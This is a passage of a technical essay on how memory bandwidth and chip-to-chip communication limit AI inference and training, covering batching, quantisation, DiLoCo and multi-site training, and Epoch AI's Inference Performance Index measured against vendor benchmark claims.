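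But a provider can keep the attention memory of a text the model has already read and reuse it. The 100 ms then disappears, and the 7 ms of data movement exceeds the 3 ms of arithmetic. On these figures, memory is the limit when less than about 4% of the prompt is new. With the measured efficiencies, the threshold rises to about 12%.

Coding agents, AI systems that work on a program over many steps, easily stay below this threshold. At each step, the agent resends the whole history of its work with a little new text at the end. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a benchmark made from recorded sessions of such agents. The median prompt is 140,000 tokens long, and a provider could at best reuse 99.2% of it, which leaves about 1,100 new tokens to read. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long requests with many steps now dominate the traffic of companies that run AI models.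 If so, bandwidth limits a large and growing part of what language models do.

Long histories also take up a lot of space. The attention memory of a 128,000-token text in Kimi K2.6 is about 4.5 billion bytes, so a GB200 rack has room for just under 2,900 such users. But reading the rack's whole memory once would take 23 ms at peak bandwidth, and about 78 ms at the measured 30% of peak. Without shortcuts, the rack would have to repeat this read for each token, so each user would get about 13 tokens per second, well below the 35 that Epoch AI regards as the minimum for acceptable service. The provider would have to turn users away long before the memory was full.

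### Trading arithmetic for bandwidth

Engineers have found several ways to get more output from each byte moved, often by doing extra arithmetic. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding FLOP/s.

Batching, which serves many users with each pass through the weights, makes large models affordable to run. In Epoch AI's ideal figures, increasing the batch from 100 users to 870 multiplies the rack's total output by about six and slows each user by less than a third. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because the chip has to load all the weights but uses only a few of them on each token. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* that the balance point is about 300 users multiplied by the ratio of total to active weights. He uses a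 ratio of 8 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and gets a little over 2,000 users, but his own figures of 700 billion total and 37 billion active weights imply a ratio of 19 and about 5,700 users.

Using fewer bits per weight means moving fewer bytes. This does little to change which resource is the limit, since chips with circuits for small formats also calculate faster in them, but it makes the model cheaper to run. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models Llama 3 70B on H100s at the balance of price and speed that customers seem to prefer. With 16-bit weights, the model generates 83 tokens per second for each user at $0.70 per million tokens. At 8 bits it generates 99 for $0.37, and at 4 bits 122 for $0.23. Each halving of the bits cuts the cost by more than a third but raises the speed by only about a fifth, because delays between chips don't shrink with the weights.

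For long texts, engineers gain most by compressing the attention memory. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360,000 bytes for every token. With a text of 100,000 tokens, the chips must load 36 billion bytes for each user every time the model writes a token. At $2 an hour per H100, this loading alone costs about $6 per million tokens written. Once a batch has more than seven users, the chips load more attention memory than weights.

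DeepSeek-V3 instead stores a compressed summary of each token, which takes about 60,000 bytes, a sixth as much, but each new token needs about four times as much attention arithmetic as in an ordinary design. Erdil concludes that models of this kind are often limited by arithmetic with texts as short as 10,000 tokens, whereas ordinary models with long texts are always limited by memory. Kimi K2.6 uses the same method but is still limited by memory when it writes from a long stored text on a GB200 rack. This is partly because it has half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3, and so does half as much arithmetic on each stored number.

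Kimi K3, the next model in the series, goes further. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text gets. Only the other 24 store data for every token. A text of a million tokens takes up about 25 billion bytes, roughly a thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 70B would need.

Speculative decoding helps with writing in general. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, loading its weights and attention memory only once. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with. If it accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes γ guesses, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per pass is:

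V = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

With five guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, that is about 3.4 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the best systems write three times as fast this way for the same number of users. The gain for the whole system is smaller, 1.6 to 2 times, because the method doesn't speed up reading. Erdil found that it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second for each user, at a 12% higher cost per token.

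These methods help most when the chips are waiting for data, and some stop helping once arithmetic becomes the limit. In speculative decoding, for example, the large model checks some guesses that it then rejects, which wastes arithmetic on a chip that is already busy.

Another option is to use a diffusion model, which generates a whole passage at once and then refines it repeatedly. Ma and Patterson expect this to increase the demand for arithmetic but not for memory bandwidth. Most large language models still write one token at a time.

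### What large batches cost in speed

Serving many users at once makes each token cheaper but slower to arrive, because the chips have to load everyone's attention memory before any user gets the next token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured on current chips, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the output of each chip about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

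According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, some AI coding services offer a "fast mode" that delivers tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. A very slow mode would save much less, because the cost per token stops falling once the batch is large enough to use all the chip's arithmetic capacity.

A provider can also try to speed up writing by splitting the model across more chips, so that each one has fewer weights to load. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time even if the messages are tiny. Erdil describes the trade-off with a formula for the time per token on N chips:

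time per token = 2·L·k·d·(√N − 1) + W ÷ (N·bandwidth)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer, d the delay for one hop between chips, and W the size of the weights in bytes. As the provider adds chips, the second term falls but the first rises. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, with four exchanges per layer and a delay of a millionth of a second, the time per token is lowest with 26 chips, at about 4.3 ms, or 234 tokens per second. Delays between chips take up about 60% of that time.

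In this simple version, the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much as the cheapest. Real prices vary much more because the links between chips also have limited bandwidth, and every user in a batch adds data for them to carry. To answer faster, a provider has to shrink the batch below the size that keeps the arithmetic units busy, so each token uses more chip time. Mixture-of-experts models also load the links because the chips must send each token to whichever chip holds the right expert. Schreiber calculates that with large batches, this exchange can take longer than loading data from memory.

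Latency therefore limits the speed of a single answer as much as bandwidth does. Erdil estimates that for short texts, doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by at most about 20%. Groq's chips keep all their data in fast on-chip memory and have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but they were only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia systems.

SemiAnalysis found the same problem on newer hardware. With the Chinese model GLM-5 in an 8-bit format, a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has enough memory bandwidth to generate about 1,500 tokens per second for a single user. Ordinary software reached at most 136 on any system tested, mainly because a chip starts and stops thousands of small programs as it works, and each start takes time. TileRT, software that runs the whole model as one continuous program, reached 494 with no change to the hardware. That is a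 third of what the bandwidth would allow, and TileRT serves one user at a time.

### Faster thinking or more copies

The feedback arguments about chips depend on two different kinds of progress, and bandwidth affects them differently. Solomonoff's version needs more AI researchers for the same money. If those researchers worked through short, unfamiliar texts in large batches, arithmetic would limit them, and a company could still run about two-thirds as many copies as peak FLOP/s implies. The bandwidth objection would then be weak.

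AI systems that do research are more likely to resemble coding agents. They build up a long history of notes, code and results, reread it at every step, and add long chains of reasoning. When most of that history is already stored, memory bandwidth limits how many of these systems a rack can run, and extra arithmetic speed would go unused. The objection is strongest here, though designers can weaken it by building models that load less data for each new token. Kimi K3 loads far less than Mistral Large 2 and would be much less constrained, so a forecast that counts only the bandwidth of the chips would miss much of the progress.

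Yudkowsky's version depends on each researcher thinking faster, and bandwidth is only part of what limits that. The earlier estimate of how long slow memory would delay an intelligence explosion assumed that doubling bandwidth doubles thinking speed. On Erdil's figures for short texts, doubling bandwidth makes a model only about 25% faster, so doubling thinking speed would take about three doublings of bandwidth. If bandwidth doubled every 2.3 years of research, Yudkowsky's model would reach infinity after about ten years instead of 3.3.

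That estimate assumes that nobody shortens the delays between chips or finds better software, and TileRT shows how quickly software can help. Even so, it suggests that an AI's thinking speed would increase much less with each new generation of chips than the chips' FLOP/s, or even their bandwidth.

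## Does communication between chips limit the size of training runs?

A single rack of chips can serve thousands of users, but training a large model takes far more hardware. Llama 3.1 405B needed about 16,000 chips for two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, so one chip would have taken about 2,700 years even if the model had fit in its memory. By November 2026 the Colossus 2 site run by SpaceX had about 550,000 Nvidia chips working together (Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, in German). Developers rarely let a run last more than six months, because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end. Larger runs therefore need more chips, and the chips have to exchange more data every second.

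### What the chips exchange

Training repeats one step, often hundreds of thousands of times or more. The chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and work out how to adjust each weight to improve the predictions. This set of adjustments, one number per weight, is the gradient. The chips then change the weights and start the next batch.

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients once per step, before updating the weights, so the copies stay identical. The amount of data they exchange depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each group processes.

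If the model is too big for one chip, engineers also have to split the model itself across several chips, which then exchange intermediate results. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the multiplications within a layer and combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications. These exchanges are so frequent that engineers use tensor parallelism only over the fastest links, such as Nvidia's NVLink.

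Large runs combine these methods. The Falcon-180B run used 64 copies of the model, each cut into 8 stages, with each stage split across 8 chips, for a total of 4,096 chips. This keeps traffic down because the number of chips is the product of the three numbers, while the traffic grows roughly with their sum.

### How long one exchange takes

A simple formula gives the time for one exchange:

time = bytes ÷ bandwidth + latency

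Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates the communication time for an extreme case, a model with 72 trillion weights trained at 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites form a ring of optical fibre 4,800 km long, and each link carries 6 quadrillion bits, or 750 trillion bytes, per second. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 144 trillion bytes, which takes 0.19 seconds to send. A signal in fibre takes 5 millionths of a second per kilometre, which adds 0.024 seconds for the whole ring. One exchange takes about 0.22 seconds in total. Over an ordinary business internet connection of 10 billion bits per second, it would take 32 hours.

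The 0.22 seconds for each exchange is short compared with the time the chips spend calculating between exchanges. In this scenario they process 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, they have 4.8 seconds for each step. Even if the chips stopped calculating during each exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer.

Large batches make slow links matter less because a bigger batch means more arithmetic per step but no more data to exchange. DeepSeek-V3's training used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the 72-trillion-weight model would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and the exchange in each step would take almost as long as the arithmetic.

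Batches can't usefully grow forever, though. Each batch gives an estimate of the best way to adjust the weights, and a larger batch gives a more precise estimate. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra precision hardly speeds up learning, and most of the extra arithmetic is wasted. Public research suggests that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Epoch AI got its 1.1 billion tokens by extending that rule to far more text than anyone has trained on, so its conclusion depends on the rule holding there.

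If the batch stays the same, adding chips helps less and less. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from using *n* times as many chips when a share *s* of the time cannot shrink:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

In the example, the exchange takes 0.22 seconds of a 5.02-second step, so *s* is about 4.4%. Ten times as many chips would make the run only 7.2 times as fast, and no number of chips could make it more than about 23 times as fast. Developers avoid this limit by increasing the batch size along with the number of chips, as far as the critical batch size allows.

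### The limits that Epoch AI predicted in 2024

Forecasters measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. As of 2024, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵. That year, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits on the growth of training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays between chips. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

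Epoch AI's work on data movement, also from 2024, gave two thresholds for runs of three months. Above 2 × 10²⁸ operations, chips would spend more and more time waiting for data, so training larger models would be possible but much less efficient. Above 2 × 10³¹ operations, the delays alone would use up the three months, however many chips developers bought.

Epoch AI calls this second threshold the latency wall. Suppose that a model has 120 layers and that engineers split it so finely that the chips must exchange results four times per layer in every step, with a delay of 9 millionths of a second each time. A step then takes at least 4.3 thousandths of a second, so three months has room for about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, that is 7.2 quadrillion tokens. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which allows about 360 trillion weights (Epoch AI rounds this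 to 400 trillion). The general formula is:

largest number of weights = training time × batch size ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

The limit is lower when training must finish sooner. A company that wanted to finish in a week could train a model only a thirteenth as large. Since the total arithmetic grows with the square of the model's size, the company's largest run would be about 10²⁹ operations.

Faster chips do not raise these limits by themselves. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 has a lower efficient limit than the older A100, because its arithmetic speed improved more than its bandwidth. Each H100 finishes its share of the work sooner and then waits longer for data.

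Larger batches can reconcile the two analyses, which seem to conflict because the run that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030 is ten times larger than its efficient limit. A study published days before Epoch AI's paper found that the critical batch size grows faster with the amount of training text than Epoch AI had assumed. Using that result, Epoch AI raised the efficient limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰.

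No training run has yet reached even the lower figure. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ in late 2027. Epoch AI's 23-site scenario involves a larger run, of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, and assumes that chips would work at 30% of their peak speed, which is ordinary. But it also assumes that engineers have solved the problems of coordinating chips within each site, which were the subject of the 2024 analysis.

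### Training across several sites

Companies have spread training over several sites mainly because they cannot get enough power in one place. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) described single-site training as close to its limits because of power, permits and construction times. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. It broke the data exchanged between the sites into small pieces and sent them while the chips were calculating, so the distance added little time.

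Larger projects followed. In November 2025 Microsoft linked a new site in Atlanta to one about 700 miles away in Wisconsin (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*). Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several buildings in one region. By October 2026 Meta had finished the cluster's first stage and used it to train its Muse models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* (in German). Techstrong.it reports that Meta's network carries 16 to 48 quadrillion bits per second between each pair of regions, several times the link speed in Epoch AI's scenario.

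These announcements do not prove that anyone trains a single model synchronously across distant sites. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager says that the network of sites supports "one complex job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that training is now a mixture of workloads, and that the network lets developers assign each one to suitable hardware. Many of these workloads need little communication between sites. Within each site, Microsoft worked hard to shorten the cables, even building on two storeys.

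Links between sites are cheap compared with the sites themselves. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches for its 23 sites would cost about $410 million, against some $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips. It still expects companies to prefer single large sites, because long networks are harder to run and need permits in many places. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were developing equipment to link sites, and noted that better optics cannot remove the delay over long distances.

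### Exchanging less often

Google DeepMind researchers proposed another solution in 2023, called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, apply that average to the copy they all started from, and continue from the result. If they do this every 100 steps, they exchange a hundredth as much data as they would by averaging after every step. But the copies become different between averages, so the final model may be worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

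*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compares DiLoCo, with an exchange every 30 steps, to ordinary training for models of different sizes. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A positive figure in the table means that DiLoCo did worse.

| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
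|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot more arithmetic. On the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, a model needs about 25% more arithmetic to make up a 1.1% difference and about 6% more to make up 0.3%. Training with two copies did not raise the loss at the larger sizes. With four copies, the increase in loss shrank as models grew, but it was no smaller at 10 billion weights than at 2.4 billion. This may be because Charles and colleagues predicted the largest model's settings from their formulas instead of tuning them.

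The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from the same data that going from one copy of the model to eight is like dividing the available computing by 1.5. If the trend is naively extended to 10,000 copies, training would need six times as much arithmetic as centralised training to reach the same quality.

In the original method, the sites still have to wait for one another at each exchange, so one slow or broken machine delays the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, one small piece of the model at a time, while all the sites keep training.

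In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, which adds up to more than two failures a minute. Eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues with fewer chips after a failure. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the announcement of the work, shows a wider gap, 88% against 27%, because its baseline can't continue with fewer chips.

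Douillard and colleagues also trained a real model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 billion bits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. On benchmarks, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. But their comparisons across model sizes stop at 9 billion weights, and the largest training jobs now involve trillions.

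In March 2026, the Templar project ran the biggest test outside the large companies, training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections on hardware from more than 70 contributors. Its benchmark results came close to those of Llama 2 70B, according to Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is a Fight Over Who Owns the Compute* (2026). Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the comparison shows that the method works but doesn't show that it can match the leading models.

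In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading runs. Their computation was growing 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. It thought volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips, and that this was a bigger problem than slow connections.

### Reinforcement learning

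Reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, needs much less communication between chips. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which copies of the model can do separately at any number of sites.

The sites send back only text and scores, about 40,000 bytes for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. The updated weights sent out to the sites make up more of the traffic. Sending a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes 80 seconds over a link of 100 billion bits per second. The sites can keep working during the transfer, because developers have found that attempts written by a version of the model two to five updates old still work well for training.

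Prime Intellect, a start-up, used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines around the world took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast chips can generate attempts, so reinforcement learning makes links between sites less important and each chip's memory bandwidth more important.

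Using more sites does not remove every limit on speed. The model can generate more attempts for each update, but the update still has to wait until the model has finished the attempts it uses, and very large numbers of attempts probably bring diminishing returns, as very large batches do.

### Did slow links hold back growth or only raise costs?

So far, slow links between chips have raised the cost of training without visibly slowing the growth of training runs. The arithmetic used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, and Grok 4 used about ten times as much as Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for the largest runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing speed of the leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. In those years, most measures of bandwidth between chips grew more slowly than arithmetic speed.

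The total loss of efficiency is also limited. If chips reach about 30% of their peak speed in training, perfect links and memory could make a run at most 3.3 times as large. At recent rates, training runs grow by that much in nine or ten months. Communication would slow this growth only if the share of peak speed that chips reach kept falling as runs got bigger, which Epoch AI expected to begin at around 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

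Chen and colleagues call data movement "the dominant bottleneck" for large models and say that chips now use more energy moving data than calculating. This is a strong argument for redesigning chips, but companies have been willing to pay for that energy.

Slow links may also have had an indirect effect, through local opposition to large data centres. Observer argues that companies pack so many chips into one place because training needs constant synchronisation, and that this has made the sites unpopular with their neighbours. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that companies could avoid much of this opposition by spreading a run over smaller sites, which would add less than 1% to the cost of the buildings and delay the run by a few days. If companies keep building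 giant sites, it is more likely because they are convenient than because training requires them.

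## How far is peak computing speed off as a measure of AI hardware?

Chips in large training runs reach roughly 30% of their peak speed. If that share stays the same from one generation to the next, peak speed overstates what each chip does but still gives the right growth rate. If the share changes, the growth rate is wrong too. For chips that run AI agents, the share has risen a great deal, although the bandwidth objection suggests it would fall. Between 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its peak computing speed.

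### An index built around AI agents

Epoch AI wanted a better measure than FLOP/s for inference, which means running finished models. In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Scores are in units of one GB300, the chip in Nvidia's later Blackwell racks.

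The index comes from a model of the hardware rather than a test. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request in this model uses 262,000 tokens that the system has already read and stored, and adds about 1,000 new ones. Less than half a percent of the text is new, so the workload resembles a coding agent's.

A chip's score therefore depends on its memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic speed. Memory size also matters, because it limits how many users' stored texts fit, and fast links between chips let many of them share one copy of the model. Circuits for 4-bit arithmetic raise the score too.

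A rough calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows how much memory size alone can matter. The model's weights take up 500 billion bytes, and 262,000 tokens of stored text take up about 9.2 billion bytes per user. The table shows how many users fit into the memory that the weights leave free, without considering whether the chips could reread everything fast enough.

| Group of linked chips | Memory per chip (billion bytes) | Users who fit | Users per chip |
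|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 80 | 15 | 2 |
| 8 H200s | 141 | 68 | 9 |
| 8 B300s | 270 | 180 | 23 |
| 72 GB300s | 288 | 2,200 | 31 |

The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but room for more than four times as many users, because the AI model's weights fill most of the memory in a group of eight H100s. Larger groups of chips also leave more room for users, because 72 chips need only one copy of the weights between them. Li's model gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both have the same processor, as Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports.

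### How the scores compare with peak speed

One GB300 counts as about 25 H100s on the index, but its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times that of an H100. Epoch AI also counts a GB300 as eight H200s, which implies that an H200 counts as about three H100s, even though the two chips have the same peak speed. The GB300's successor, the VR200 (the Rubin chip in Nvidia's newest racks), has about 2.2 times its capacity.

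The table lists these scores beside figures from the data sheets. The third column compares each chip's speed in the smallest number format it has circuits for, which is 8 bits for the H100 and H200 and 4 bits for the others.

| Step | Peak speed at 8 bits | Peak speed in the smallest format | Memory bandwidth | Inference Performance Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.4× | about 3× |
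| H200 to GB300 | 2.5× | 7.6× | 1.7× | 8× |
| GB300 to VR200 | 3.5× | 2.3× | 2.4× | 2.2× |

Much of the mismatch between the H200 and the GB300 comes from measuring both in 8-bit arithmetic. Allowing for the GB300's 4-bit circuits almost removes the mismatch, but this is partly luck, because arithmetic is not the main limit on this kind of work. The same correction doesn't explain the threefold gap between the H100 and the H200, which differ only in memory.

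In the move to Rubin (VR200), Nvidia raised 8-bit speed 3.5-fold but kept memory at 288 billion bytes per chip, and agent capacity rises only 2.2-fold. A forecaster who relied on 8-bit speed would therefore overestimate the gain from Rubin, after underestimating the gain from Blackwell.

### The world's capacity to run agents

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 18 November) applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, their total capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% chance the true figure lies between 4.2 and 5.1. Their total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity thus doubled about every five and a half months, and peak speed about every nine.

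The difference comes mainly from Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 provided about 73% of the agent capacity and 50% of the peak speed. Per unit of peak speed, they offered about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as the average of the other chips. Google's Ironwood chips supplied another 14% of the agent capacity.

Peak computing speed understated the growth in agent capacity in 2025 by a factor of almost 1.8, so marking down forecasts based on FLOP/s to account for bandwidth would have made them worse. The bandwidth objection is right that memory limits agent work. But total bandwidth was keeping pace with total computing speed, and buyers were replacing chips that had little memory and slow links with chips that had much more memory and much faster links.

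Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the capacity of the whole stock grew 4.6-fold. The move from the H200 to the GB300 was also an unusually large step.

The choice of measure also affects counts of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s by peak speed in the third quarter of 2026. The number could be quite different for agent work. A GB300, for example, counts as 2.5 H100s by peak speed and 25 for agent work.

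### A check on Kimi K3

When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The index doesn't account for how mature the software is or how efficiently a particular model runs, so some shortfall is unsurprising.

If every kind of chip fell short by half, the growth estimate would not change. The worst case for Epoch AI's conclusion is that only Blackwell chips fall short. Halving Blackwell's 73% share of the 2026 total would cut that total from 4.6 to 2.9 times the 2025 total. Some of the 2025 stock was Blackwell too, and halving those chips' capacity would raise the growth estimate. Agent capacity would therefore still have grown at least 2.9-fold, slightly more than the 2.6-fold growth in peak speed. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would have grown about 2.7-fold, barely faster than peak speed.

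The check is limited, though, because it covers only one model on one chip. Kimi K3 also needs unusually little attention memory, so the check is weaker evidence about models that need more.

### More memory on the same processor

Two pairs of Nvidia chips allow a cleaner comparison, because Nvidia changed some features and left others alone. The first pair is the H100 and the H200, which have the same arithmetic speed, though the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. In MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, eight H100s answered 84.2 questions per second with the model Llama 2 70B and eight H200s answered 118.5, according to Alpha One Index's *AI Inference Benchmark Index*. That 41% gain is very close to the gain in bandwidth. It is far smaller than the threefold gain in Epoch AI's index because the questions are short, so stored text takes up little memory.

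Nvidia's GB300 has 50% more 4-bit speed than the GB200 with the same bandwidth, though it also has more memory. The following figures are each system's total output, from Nvidia's list of MLPerf results, divided by its number of chips.

| Model | GB200 (rack of 72) | GB300 (rack of 72) | B300 (group of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6,750 | 8,660 | 8,790 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 12,220 | 14,530 | 13,940 |
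| Llama 3.1 405B | 215 | 271 | 246 |

*Tokens per second per chip. The DeepSeek-R1 figure for the GB300 comes from four linked racks.*

The GB300 produces 19 to 28% more output than the GB200. Its peak speed is 50% higher and its bandwidth is the same, so the gain falls between those expected from each measure alone. Part of it may come from the extra memory or from better software.

Epoch AI's index gives a chip in a 72-chip rack almost twice the capacity of one in a group of eight, but in these tests the advantage ranges from nothing to 10%, as the last two columns show. The tests use texts much shorter than 262,000 tokens, and large groups should help most when texts are long and users want fast answers. Even so, a buyer whose users send short questions would overpay by choosing chips on the index alone.

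### Why one number cannot rank the chips

Measured speed also depends on how many users the system serves. In MLPerf results from November 2026, reported by Nexithon Technologies, a Vera Rubin rack produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests. Each user got 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five simultaneous requests, the same type of system gave each user 161 tokens per second but produced only 804 in total, about a sixtieth of its output with 1,536.

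Chipmakers can therefore choose conditions that favour their newest product. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reported for Nvidia that Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as much per megawatt as GB300 racks on coding-agent sessions. Epoch AI's model gives a gain of 2.2 times per chip. Measuring both gains per chip would widen the gap, because a Rubin chip uses more power than a GB300.

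More likely, "up to" refers to a high speed for each user, at which the older racks can serve very few people at once. Dividing by that small number makes the ratio very large. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Vera Rubin had a more than tenfold advantage per watt at equal response speed in MLPerf's preliminary results for Kimi K3, while the gain in training was at most twofold per chip.

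Independent tests make such choices visible. SemiAnalysis continually runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark, on chips from several makers. The benchmark tests requests of fixed length and, in a part called AgentX, long coding sessions with many steps (SemiAnalysis, *About InferenceX*). In February, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) presented the second version, which compared Nvidia's H100, B200 and GB300 systems with AMD's chips.

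NVIDIA used InferenceX data to advertise "up to 50x better performance" for the GB300. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports that the 50-fold figure is output per megawatt compared with the H100's generation, and that the largest cost savings came where users wanted fast replies. For prompts of 128,000 tokens, a GB300 rack cut the cost per token by at most a third compared with a GB200 rack.

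Another benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve within set limits on speed and delay. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, according to NVIDIA. The requests averaged about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the length in Epoch AI's model. The gap was still much larger than the eightfold gap in Epoch AI's index would suggest, so long texts are not the only thing that limits older chips.

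Software can matter as much as a new generation of hardware. IT-Online reports that Nvidia's software raised the GB200's output up to fivefold in four months on work that needs fast replies. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture-capital firm Wing, collects cases in which the chips were identical or equally fast but another part of the system changed. The gains in output ranged from 1.9-fold with more bandwidth to 19-fold with better software.

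Storage outside the chip can also substitute for memory on it. WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours. Adding a shared flash store for text the system had already read raised output 3.7-fold. Without the store, 60% of the reading repeated earlier work. WEKA sells such storage, but the result fits what Quilici and colleagues found when they built AgentX, which is that long sessions fill the high-bandwidth memory and providers have to move stored text to ordinary memory or disks.

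*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the arithmetic needed per byte of bandwidth and per byte of memory varies widely between chatbots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. Epoch AI's index is a good guide to agents with very long histories, but peak speed would be more informative for a company that mostly uses AI to read new documents.

### How export rules changed measures

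The US government also had to choose how to measure AI chips when it restricted their sale to China, and chipmakers had a strong reason to exploit any weakness in its choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls American exports, has changed the measure several times since 2022.

BIS's October 2022 rule applied to chips that met both a speed threshold and a bandwidth threshold. The speed threshold was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, which gives a chip roughly the same score in every number format. An H100 scores about 15,800. The bandwidth threshold was 600 billion bytes per second to and from other chips. BIS wanted to keep China from building AI supercomputers, which need both fast chips and fast links between them.

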